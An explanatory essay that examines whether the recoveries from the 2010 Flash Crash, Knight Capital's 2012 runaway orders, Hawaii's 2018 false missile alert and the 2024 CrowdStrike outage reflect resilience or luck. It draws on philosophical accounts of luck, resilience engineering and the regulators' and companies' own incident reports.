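# Whether recovered automation failures show resilience or luck

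## Four automation failures that ended, and two ways to read them

An automation failure happens when machines carry out a mistaken instruction, often faster than the people in charge can intervene. Four such failures became well known between 2010 and 2024: the Flash Crash in the US stock market, the runaway orders of the brokerage Knight Capital, Hawaii's false missile alert, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Each spread through many connected computers within minutes, and each ended without bringing down the wider system around it. This could mean that networks of connected machines can absorb a single error, or that circumstances were favorable these four times and may not be the next time.

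### What happened

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell and recovered in the same way, and the indices closed about 3 percent down, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the futures regulator. Prices steadied after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused one heavily traded futures contract for five seconds, as the trade outlet FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

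On 1 August 2012, outdated code on one of Knight Capital's servers began sending orders to the stock market without registering that it had already filled them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case against the firm, reports that 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost over $460 million.

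At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile during what should have been a drill. The agency announced on social media 13 minutes later that the alarm was false, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction over the alert systems that had carried the warning, according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator.

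On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its security software. Machines that downloaded it between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC were liable to crash, according to the company's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million restarted repeatedly. Customers and CrowdStrike staff got many machines running again within hours. About 99 percent were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

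These errors did not all spread in the same way. In a cascade, one error causes further failures in connected parts of a system. The Flash Crash was a cascade. Traders told investigators that they were buying the falling futures and selling matching baskets of shares, which carried the fall from the futures market into the stock market. In a fan-out, a single source sends an error to many recipients at once, and the recipients do not pass it on. Hawaii's alert was a fan-out. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC official Nicole McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that the four national wireless carriers transmitted the alert within seconds and that the system gave them no discretion to question it. The phones that received it did not forward it to other phones. The CrowdStrike update also went from one source to millions of machines. Knight's case is harder to classify because one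 firm sent all the bad orders, but those orders moved share prices and so changed what other investors paid or received.

Shutting off the source of a fan-out stops it from reaching anyone new, but a cascade may continue after the first error has stopped, because by then other parts of the system are producing failures.

All four failures had a bounded outcome, meaning that the failure stopped spreading and normal service returned, whatever harm remained. This standard is modest enough to include Knight, whose losses were ruinous for a firm of its size, because the orders stopped and the market went on trading. Normal service can also return long after a failure stops spreading. The faulty CrowdStrike file endangered new machines for 78 minutes, but repairs took some customers days.

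### The two arguments

The resilience reading takes the endings as evidence about coupled systems in general, that is, systems whose parts depend on one another closely enough for trouble in one to reach the rest. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. In four separate cases an error entered a coupled system and spread quickly.
2. In all four the outcome was bounded.
3. General features of such systems kept it bounded, such as automatic pauses, staff with the authority to disconnect a machine, spare channels of communication and reserves of money.
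4. Other coupled systems have these features too, and will have them when the next error arrives.
5. So the four endings are evidence that coupled systems absorb single errors.

The luck reading starts from the same facts:

1. In all four cases the outcome was bounded.
2. It was bounded because the harm happened to be reversible (people could undo it afterwards at acceptable cost), or because the parts happened to be loosely connected, or because the error struck at a favorable moment.
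3. Nobody had arranged those conditions as a protection, and they could easily have been different.
4. The next failure may therefore meet other conditions.
5. So the four endings say little about how the next failure will end.

Both arguments accept that the damage was limited, so the fact that markets recovered and computers restarted doesn't favor either one. They disagree about what limited it, at the third step of the first argument and the second and third steps of the second. This is a question about causes that one can investigate case by case, and the answer may differ among the four failures.

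Someone who wins that dispute for the resilience reading must still defend its fourth step, which extends the conclusion from these systems to others. A trading pause may explain why share prices recovered, but it would not help a hospital whose computers have crashed. The luck reading has its own weakness, since it implies only that the endings are poor evidence and gives no reason to expect the next failure to be a catastrophe. It is also very easy to apply after the fact. Any success would have been a failure if enough had been different, so the luck reading needs a limit on how much we may imagine changing.

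### What makes an outcome lucky

In *The modal account of luck*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends an account that sets such a limit. On this account, an outcome is lucky if it occurs but fails to occur in situations very close to the actual one, with the same relevant starting conditions. A lottery win is the standard example. With the same rules, draw and ticket purchase, the winner would have lost if a few balls had fallen slightly differently.

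An outcome can be lucky in this sense even if it was likely. The philosophical paper *On luck and modality* points out that a man who survives a round of Russian roulette is lucky, although his chance of surviving was five in six. A recovery could likewise have been probable and still have depended on something small.

Luck also comes in degrees, and philosophers have tried to measure them. If the measure is how small a change would have spoiled the outcome, every losing lottery ticket turns out to be terribly unlucky, because a win was only a few balls away. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson proposed a formula that avoids this result:

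ml(E) = ∫₀^∞ w(x) · (1 − d(E, x)) dx

Here x is the distance of an imagined situation from the actual one, and d(E, x) is the density of situations at that distance in which the outcome E still occurs, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The weight w(x) is near 1 for situations almost identical to the actual one and falls toward 0 as they become more distant. The score is high, and the outcome very lucky, when E fails to occur in a large share of close situations. Nobody can compute this score for a stock market crash, but the formula gives a reasonably exact meaning to the claim that an outcome fails in many close situations, because it accounts for both the size of a change and how often the outcome fails after changes of that size.

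*On luck and modality* raises two difficulties. First, Carter and Peterson give some weight to every possible situation, including those in which the people involved were never born, and by that standard nearly everything that happens is very lucky. Pritchard's requirement to hold the relevant starting conditions fixed solves this, but the second difficulty is that the verdict then depends on which conditions one fixes.

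The paper illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Sophie buries a treasure at the one spot on an island where roses will grow. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing of the treasure, digs there to plant a rose bush and finds it. If we hold the soil, the depth of the chest and both people's love of roses fixed, Vincent finds the treasure every time, so his find was not lucky on the modal account. If we allow that the chest could lie six feet down, he misses it in the situations where it does. Knowing everything about the possible situations does not settle which description is right.

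The same problem would arise for the four failures. If the hour of the Flash Crash is held fixed, one cannot ask whether the hour helped. A workable rule is to fix the error and everything people had set up beforehand to deal with errors (the safeguards, the procedures, the staffing), and to let the rest vary a little. A recovery is then lucky if it depended on conditions that the system did not control and that could easily have been different. Both requirements are needed. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, but it is hardly luck that the sun comes up tomorrow. This rule does not answer the philosophical objection, since someone could still propose another way of fixing the conditions. But under it, anyone who calls a recovery lucky has to name the condition that might have been different.

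### What counts as resilience

"Resilience" has at least as many meanings as luck. The safety researcher David Woods sorted the technical uses of the word into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015). Three of them describe what a system can do during a single failure. It can absorb the shock and carry on, which engineers often call robustness. It can break down and return to normal, which Woods calls rebound. It can also stretch when a surprise pushes it past its design limits, which he calls graceful extensibility and which in practice usually means that people improvise. The fourth, the ability to keep adapting over the years as conditions change, applies less to how a failure ended than to what an organization did afterwards.

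A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Naval Postgraduate School's Energy Academic Group, gives the example of composite power poles, which withstand more than wooden poles but cost more and are harder to replace when they fail. In the CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, the affected machines did not absorb the error at all, but almost all of them recovered.

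The most disputed question is whether skilled improvisation counts as resilience, and some of the dispute is about words. Using "resilience" to mean robustness excludes improvisation from the start. Woods himself came to treat improvisation as central. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb* summarizes his later work this way: advance design takes care of the disturbances people foresaw, and resilience is what remains when nobody designed for the disturbance. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance to keep performing as required, and an improvised adjustment would satisfy that definition.

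The argument for counting improvisation as resilience is that organizations build the ability to improvise through training and slack (spare time, people and equipment), and can lose it when they economize. The argument against is that improvisation varies so much. It depends on who is at work that day and what occurs to them, and it can do damage, as when one attempted fix at Knight spread the defective behavior to seven more servers. Someone who sees only that the recovery succeeded cannot easily tell whether the response came from training or a lucky guess.

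A sensible middle position is to judge the system's capacity to recover rather than the single act of recovery. What people work out under pressure counts as resilience if they, their tools and their authority to act would have been there on another day too, but not if the right person just happened to be in the room. Resilience here means a system's capacity to limit and repair failures across a wide range of conditions, not only those that happened to hold. That range distinguishes resilience from luck, because an outcome that many small changes would have spoiled is not good evidence of such a capacity.

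### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, partly by chance, did not. In *Close encounters*, the risk researcher Robin Dillon found that people take two lessons from such events. Some see a disaster that the system avoided (a resilient near miss, in Dillon's terms), while others see a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable near miss). The facts can be the same in both cases. People who take the resilient view are less likely to prepare for the next hazard, so the choice of view matters even before anyone has shown which is correct.

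The risk consultant Peter Sandman (2014), in *What Kind of Near-miss Was Ebola?*, suggests that people react differently to close calls because they differ in what they think they already know. If a factory's staff know from long experience that a practice leads to one explosion for every few close calls, each new close call is a warning. If they have no idea of the ratio, a hundred close calls without an explosion are real evidence that the practice is fairly safe, and it is rational, not simply complacent, to find them reassuring. Sandman offers this as a hypothesis and knew of no study that had tested it, but it fits the two readings of the four failures well. People who see resilience use the endings to estimate an unknown ratio, while those who see luck take the danger as given and are little reassured by a few escapes.

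It would be unfair to call the four failures near misses at the outset, because the label implies that chance played a part, which is the point in dispute. Whether the label fits also depends on who was affected. The events of 1 August 2012 were a disaster for Knight's shareholders and could have been a near miss only for the wider market.

### Three questions for each recovery

We can use evidence to judge whether a recovery shows resilience or luck by asking what ended the failure, whether that remedy was in place beforehand, and whether it would have worked if the failure had differed in time, size or place.

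The first question requires a specific cause, such as a device, a decision or a change in the surroundings, and the end of the spreading and the repair may need separate answers. The second separates protections from accidents. By the reasoning above, a standing capacity to improvise counts as a protection, and so does a reserve of capital. The third requires a counterfactual, which changes one condition of the past event to see whether the outcome would change. The change must be small, such as a difference of a few hours, twice as many machines, or a neighboring state or exchange. Since nobody can rerun the event, the answer will be a judgment, and its strength depends on how well one understands the mechanism.

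A safeguard can pass the second question and fail the third. The outcome is then partly resilient and partly lucky, as in this invented case. At 2 a.m. a software update causes a hospital's ordering system to multiply every drug dose by ten. Over the next two hours the wards place 60 orders. The dispensing cabinets have a maximum dose programmed for most drugs, and they block 55 of the orders. The other five are for drugs without a programmed maximum, but the patients are not due to take them until morning. At 4 a.m. a pharmacist notices the error and cancels all five, and no one is hurt.

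The cabinets' part in the outcome shows resilience, because they were already in place and would have worked just as well at 8 a.m. on a busy ward. The five remaining orders did no harm only because the patients were asleep. Had the update gone wrong at 8 a.m., with ten times as many orders, the cabinets would have blocked 550 and let 50 through, and nurses would have given some of those drugs before anyone noticed. The cabinets would still have stopped more than nine in ten of the overdoses, but it would no longer be true that no one was hurt.

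Whether the pharmacist's discovery shows resilience or luck depends on facts missing from the story. If the hospital always has a pharmacist on duty at night to review orders, her discovery counts as resilience, like the cabinets. If she had stayed late to finish paperwork, it counts as luck, like the patients being asleep. The hour could also count as resilience. If a hospital installs its updates at 2 a.m. because the wards are quiet, the timing is a safeguard, though only against errors introduced by those updates.

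## How the two trading failures stopped and who paid

The Flash Crash and the Knight Capital failure struck the US stock market two years apart, and the worst of each was over within an hour. An automatic trading pause and returning buyers ended the Flash Crash, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The Knight failure ended when the firm's staff cut off its malfunctioning system, and nearly all the trades stood.

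### How the Flash Crash began

The crash started in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can hedge by selling E-Minis, because the sale makes money if share prices fall. Traders were already nervous on 6 May 2010 because of the Greek debt crisis. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator found that standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

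At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. This rule is reasonable when heavy volume means that many investors want to buy. But much of the volume that day came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, often to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

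By 2:45 p.m. few other buyers remained. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the E-Mini had lost more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

CME, the Chicago exchange where E-Minis trade, denied that the sale was at fault. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume and that the seller was hedging part of a $75 billion portfolio, a normal practice. The regulators' staff were more concerned with the speed of the sale. The seller had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand, but on 6 May the program took about 20 minutes.

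CME's reply still makes it hard to cite the Flash Crash as a single error that a market absorbed. The program ran as its owner had instructed, and nobody mistyped a number or ran the wrong code. If there was a mistake, it was using that program in so thin a market.

### What the five-second pause contributed

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic CME safeguard called Stop Price Logic stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The safeguard exists because of stop orders, which investors use to limit their losses by selling once the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, each of these sales can push the price down to the level that sets off the next one.

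The safeguard checks for the start of such a chain. If executing the triggered stop orders would move the price more than a preset distance (six index points for the E-Mini), the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. During the pause, traders can enter orders at a specified price and change or cancel existing orders, but they cannot enter new market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Trading then resumes with the accumulated orders.

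Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, described the last second before the pause in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, which he gave to a House subcommittee on CME's behalf. The E-Mini was trading just under 1070 when sales by several parties took it down to 1062. That triggered a stop order to sell 150 contracts, which moved the price to 1058.25. A second stop order for 150 contracts was then triggered and took the price to 1056, the low of the day. After the pause, the E-Mini reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes.

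The mutual fund company's program was still selling when prices rebounded, which is better evidence than the timing alone that the pause caused the rebound. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. The fall therefore can't have ended because the program stopped selling. Regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

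Duffy also compared the E-Mini with the equivalent fund on the stock market. The two had fallen almost in step until the pause. Then the E-Mini stopped falling, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. The pause may not explain the difference, because Duffy also told the subcommittee that futures tend to anticipate movements in shares. If so, the E-Mini might have turned first without any pause.

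He also said that in the final second, when the price reached 1056, several firms began buying again and absorbed the sales, so some buyers may have returned just before the pause took effect. In Senate testimony later that month, Duffy (2010) added that the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, which had jumped to 6.5 points, stayed that wide for less than a millisecond. CME also had an obvious interest in crediting its own safeguard.

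Other pauses have worked less well. The Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Halted by 'Circuit Breaker'* (1990) describes a two-minute halt in S&P 500 futures on the same exchange, after which prices fell almost to the next limit before they rallied. A pause only helps if buyers want to buy. On 6 May they did, because nothing had happened since 2:30 p.m. to make large American companies worth 5 percent less. If a major bank had failed then, a five-second pause would probably have changed little.

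In March 2020, news of the pandemic drove prices down far enough to trigger halts across the whole US stock market. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these market-wide circuit breakers, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed volatility without causing harm. Calming volatility is a more modest benefit than reversing a fall, but it is probably closer to what pauses usually do.

The 2010 pause probably helped, though nobody can say how much of the rebound it caused. To the extent it helped, it counts as resilience, because CME had installed it beforehand to interrupt this kind of chain and it acted without anyone having to notice the problem. It should have worked even if the seller had been twice as large or had started an hour earlier. But it depended on buyers who thought the price was too low, and it covered only one part of the market.

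### The second failure, in individual shares

While the E-Mini was recovering, many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) continued to fall. Buyers had disappeared in these markets too, partly because of safeguards. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price movements. When the E-Mini plunged, many of these systems paused at about the same time.

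Staff at each firm then had to check whether the prices were real and how much more risk the firm could take. Some firms came back with worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Each firm was taking a sensible precaution, but together they took the buyers out of a market that was still open. CME's pause had avoided this problem by stopping the sellers as well.

Investors who had placed market orders now sold at whatever price was left. Sometimes this was a stub quote, an absurd price such as one cent at which nobody expects to trade. Market makers post stub quotes only to meet their obligation to quote some price.

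The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too far too fast, but other exchanges did not have to slow down with it. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011), in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, list the times of the slowdowns and price lows for three companies. Procter & Gamble went into slow trading at 2:45:52 p.m. and reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15. Accenture went into slow trading at 2:46:10 and within two minutes had traded at one cent. 3M had already passed its low when its slow trading began. Duffy blamed the inconsistent rules, which in his view sent orders to places with even fewer buyers. The times for the first two companies fit this explanation but don't prove it, since both shares might have kept falling anyway.

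The market also had circuit breakers that could halt all trading at once, but they were never triggered. According to Duffy, the Dow Jones index fell just under 10 percent, at a time of day when only a 20 percent fall would have halted trading.

This second failure ended because firms checked their data, decided the prices were wrong and began buying again. By about 3 p.m. most shares were trading at sensible prices. The traders and risk managers who did the checking would have been there on another day too, so their part in the recovery counts as resilience. But no rule required their firms to come back. Some told investigators they had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and the firms came back quickly because there had been none.

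The exchanges later filled part of this gap. By March 2020, according to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a 7 percent fall halted the whole market for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall halted it again, and a 20 percent fall ended trading for the day. Individual shares had their own limits, based on their average price over the preceding five minutes. These rules should help in a similar crash, but they aren't evidence that the market was resilient in 2010.

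### Would price limits have helped?

To test different rules, Lee and colleagues built an artificial market with three stocks, each traded in two places, and an index based on them. The traders were computer programs. Eighteen placed random orders, 27 followed trends by buying what was rising and selling what was falling, and nine traded on gaps between the index and the stocks. Other programs acted as market makers, started a rush of selling, or sold automatically after large losses. Each run lasted 900 simulated seconds, and trading slowed first in one place and then in the other, much as it had in New York.

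Lee and colleagues ran nine versions of the simulation. Capping how much any one trader could hold made the price swings more violent. Trading in periodic auctions, which removes the advantage of speed, made no obvious difference, and neither did freezing the published prices during a slowdown. Price limits helped more. A limit took effect when a price fell more than a set percentage below a reference price, which the simulation updated every 60 seconds. They concluded that the best setting was between 20 and 30 percent, because a 40 percent limit acted too late and a 10 percent limit interfered needlessly.

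Their detailed figures are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Here are the largest falls in two of the simulated stocks, compared with Lee and colleagues' baseline version.

| Price limit | Largest fall, stock A | Largest fall, stock B |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 98% | 2% |
| 40% | 84% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 39% |
| 20% | 48% | 19% |
| 10% | 18% | 33% |

Stock A did better with every limit, while Stock B, which hardly fell in the baseline, did much worse with all of them. Some of the simulated traders act at random, so much of the variation may be chance, and the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

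A 20 percent limit would not have taken effect in the futures market during the Flash Crash, because the E-Mini lost only 5 to 7 percent over several minutes. At most, the limit could have prevented the extreme prices in individual shares. Lee and colleagues themselves note that a limit does nothing about a real excess of sellers over buyers.

In simulations reported in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta, 2023), price limits and trading halts had basically the same effect when they used the same price range and time window. Limits did worse if the exchange moved them before traders' old orders had expired, because unfilled sell orders then piled up at many different prices and kept the price from rising again. Mizuta cautions that this advantage of halts applies only to individual stocks, and only when erroneous orders caused the fall.

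*Market Microstructure Design and Flash Crashes*, a simulation study from Caltech, reports that switching to call auctions, in which orders accumulate and then trade together, brought back buyers and prices more effectively than temporarily halting trading. CME's pause falls between the two, because traders could still submit orders during it. This makes CME's claim for its pause more plausible, although the periodic auctions in Lee and colleagues' market had no such benefit.

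### The trades that the exchanges cancelled

Prices recovered when buyers returned, but that did not help people who had already sold for a few cents. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. about 2 billion shares changed hands, more than 98 percent at prices within 10 percent of their 2:40 level. The rest included over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 percent above or below that level. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of those trades.

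Their rules already allowed them to undo "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those at prices so far from normal that something must have gone wrong. But they set the 60 percent threshold only after the event, so nobody could take it into account while trading.

Suppose two investors, Ruth and Peter, each own 100 shares trading at $50 at 2:40 p.m., and both have placed stop orders. Ruth's shares sell at $20.50, down 59 percent, and Peter's sell at $19.50, down 61 percent. By the close, the price is back at $49. Ruth's sale stands, so she has $2,050 instead of shares worth $4,900. The exchanges cancel Peter's sale and return his shares, which leaves him $2,850 better off than Ruth even though his shares sold at a lower price.

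Any threshold will separate some pair of investors in this way, but people who know a threshold in advance can plan for it, for example by attaching a minimum price to their stop orders. Many real investors were in Ruth's position. Procter & Gamble's low of $39.37 was about 37 percent below the highest price in Lee and colleagues' data for that half hour, so anyone who sold at that low got a terrible price and had no claim to get the shares back.

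The cancellations could also hurt traders who had helped by buying as prices fell. Suppose a trading firm bought Peter's shares at $19.50 and sold them a minute later for $30. The exchanges cancel its purchase but let its sale stand, because $30 is only 40 percent below the 2:40 price. The firm now owes 100 shares it doesn't have, so it buys them at $49 and loses $1,900.

Cancelling trades raises a practical problem as well as one of fairness. Firms told investigators that the risk of cancellation was one factor they weighed before resuming trading that afternoon, and Lee and colleagues warn that the same worry could keep buyers away in a future crash. The cancellations repaired harm, much of it to small investors, but they may have weakened the mechanism that ended the crash.

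The exchanges' power to cancel trades existed before the crash and did not depend on its size or the hour, so it counts as resilience. But how much damage it repaired depended on a threshold that the exchanges chose afterwards and could easily have set at 50 or 70 percent. CME cancelled no futures trades, and investors who had sold near the low had to accept their losses. Duffy told Congress that no one had reported trading there in error.

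### How Knight's orders stopped

Unlike the Flash Crash, Knight's failure began with a plain mistake. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had written new code to take part in it. The code ran on Knight's order router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg.

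Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg started, it would not stop when an order was complete.

A technician who installed the new code missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not have a second person check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which made an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order that reached it.

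From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In its order, the SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the episode.

After trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for which Knight had set a limit of $2 million. The limit did not stop the orders because Knight had not linked it to the systems that sent them. The monitoring screen did not display the limit either, so whoever was watching had to know the figure. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one of its trading groups, so it was clearly capable of building such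 a safeguard.

In one attempt to fix the problem, the staff then made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting an update that causes trouble is often sensible, but the previous version contained Power Peg, so new customer orders now activated it on those servers too. Knight had given its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the system kept trading, and stopped it after about 45 minutes.

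Knight's staff ended the failure with a power to disconnect that they had all along, but the firm had no procedure for using it. They would presumably have stopped the orders on another day too, but it is hard to say how soon, and no automatic limit would have capped the damage in the meantime. The loss would probably have been larger if customers had sent twice as many orders to the faulty server or if the search had taken longer.

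Knight had already recovered from a smaller error of this kind but learned too little from it. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Who paid for Knight's trades

The New York exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks after Knight's failure. The common but mistaken belief that the exchanges rescued Knight by cancelling its trades may come from confusing the case with the Flash Crash, after which the exchanges cancelled trades on a large scale.

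Whether a trade is cancelled depends mainly on its price, which can be fairly normal even when the order was a mistake. In 75 of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by accident, its trades contributed to price movements of more than 5 percent, and in 37 of those the price moved by more than 10 percent. These movements were large for 45 minutes, but most were probably far below the 60 percent that the exchanges had required for cancellation two years earlier. Cancelling the trades would also have moved some of the loss to the investors who traded with Knight, who had done nothing wrong.

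Most of the trades stood, so Knight had to sell shares it had never meant to buy and buy back shares it had never meant to sell. Its own orders had tended to push prices up where it was buying and down where it was selling, which made reversing the trades expensive. The loss of more than $460 million was about 7 percent of the value of the positions. Much of this money went to other traders.

The loss fell on Knight's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before customers and lenders have to. Capital protects against a loss whatever its cause, even before anyone has found the fault, but it can run out. Knight had trouble meeting the minimum capital that regulators require of brokers, and within days it needed $400 million from outside investors in exchange for the right to most of the company's shares.

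Knight's own capital counts as resilience because it was in place beforehand, but nobody had promised the $400 million from investors in advance. The investors presumably thought the business was worth more than they were paying, and they might have thought otherwise if the loss had been twice as large or a financial crisis had been under way.

The mix of orders also helped Knight. It finished with about $3.5 billion of shares that it owned and $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. A general market fall of 5 percent would have cost it only about $18 million more, because gains on the second group would have offset most of the losses on the first. An entirely one-sided morning may be far-fetched, but two-thirds of the total could plausibly have been purchases, and the same fall would then have cost about $110 million, nearly a quarter of Knight's actual loss. Knight had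 not arranged the near balance, which came from whatever customers happened to order that morning.

### Whether the market recovered

The stock market kept working on 1 August 2012, and Knight's failure did not bring down other brokers. Knight continued to trade, but it lost its independence in July 2013, when its parent combined with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings. Whether this was a recovery depends on whether one means the market or the firm.

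There is a good case that the market recovered. Markets are supposed to survive the failure of individual firms, and it is better for the firm that made the mistake to pay than for its customers to. Knight's large loss also gave other brokers a reason to check their own software. On this view, Knight's loss of independence was not a failure of the market.

One objection is that almost any failure looks like a recovery if you look at a large enough system. The share indices recovered from the Flash Crash but Ruth did not, and the market recovered from Knight's failure but the people who owned Knight in July 2012 did not. Another objection is that the market could not recover from failures like Knight's very often, because Knight accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares and there can't be many firms of that size.

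The first objection is easy to answer by specifying which system one means. The market recovered, and Knight's business survived under new owners, but its old shareholders never got their money back. The second objection is more serious for the resilience reading. The market got through the near-failure of one large broker when its competitors were healthy and outside investors had money to spare. That is good evidence that it could survive another loss of about that size in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence that it could survive several at once.

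## How a faulty update and a false alert were corrected

In both the CrowdStrike outage and Hawaii's false missile alert, one error went out to many devices, so stopping the source protected only the devices it had not yet reached. The rest needed a correction, which would have arrived fastest through the same channel as the error. CrowdStrike had a good file ready within 78 minutes, but most of the computers that needed it had crashed and could not download it. Hawaii's alert system kept working, so phones could have received a correction a minute after the false alert, but the emergency agency had not prepared one and took 38 minutes to send it.

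### Why the update crashed computers

CrowdStrike's software monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can detect which programs start and which files they change. An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel stops the whole computer because Windows cannot safely keep running once its core has failed.

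CrowdStrike updates the software in two ways. New versions of the program go through long testing, including Microsoft certification. Between versions, the company sends small data files that list patterns of suspicious behavior for the program to look for, and one of these files caused the outage. Because the files contain no program code, the company can send them soon after its engineers learn of a new kind of attack, without another round of certification.

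CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs pass messages to one another. The feature's definition called for 21 pieces of information, but the code that collected them supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because the files that used the feature had a wildcard in the 21st position, which allowed any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists four such files that the company sent in March and April, all of which worked as intended.

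On 19 July the company sent a file with a specific pattern in the 21st position. To check that pattern, the program had to look up the 21st item in a list of 20. It read the value in memory just past the end of the list, treated it as the location of the missing item and tried to read from there. The location was invalid, so Windows halted the computer.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike ran each new file through a validation program, which approved this one because it was written on the assumption that 21 values would be available. The company's automated tests of the feature used 12 cases, all with the wildcard in the 21st position. Nobody had added the common check that stops software from reading past the end of a list.

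Even with these mistakes, CrowdStrike could have kept the outage small by trying the file on a few thousand computers first. Instead it released the file to all the computers at once, and Microsoft estimated that the outage affected about 8.5 million Windows devices.

### Why technicians had to repair the computers by hand

At 05:27 UTC CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file with a good one. Computers that came online later received the good file and never crashed, but the replacement did little for those that had already crashed.

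The faulty file was by then on their disks. When one of these computers restarted, Windows loaded CrowdStrike's software early, which makes the software hard for an attacker to get around and lets it catch malicious programs that also start early. The software read the stored file, and the computer crashed again as soon as Windows reported the next message between programs. Then it restarted and crashed again. Because the software loaded so early, the crash usually happened before the computer had connected to the internet and downloaded the replacement, which made the software hard for CrowdStrike to repair.

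CrowdStrike advised customers to try restarting, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a computer that connected quickly enough could download the corrected file before it crashed. This sometimes worked, but customers could not rely on it. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, describe the repair as slow, laborious work that required direct access to each machine.

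Typically, a technician went to the computer and started it in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that leaves out most added software. The technician then deleted the faulty file and restarted the computer normally. If the disk was encrypted, as on many company laptops, the technician also had to type in that machine's 48-digit recovery key. An organization that kept its keys on a server that had also crashed had to repair the server first.

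The outage left computers rebooting over and over, so the repair was much harder than people suggest when they say that millions of computers had to reboot. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts. If each repair took ten minutes, the work would take 7,500 hours, or more than 900 eight-hour shifts, not counting the time to walk between buildings or look up keys.

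CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by counting the Windows computers whose software was in contact with the company and comparing the count with the previous week's. By this measure, more than 97 percent were online on 24 July and about 99 percent on 29 July. The count normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the 29 July figure is close to a full recovery.

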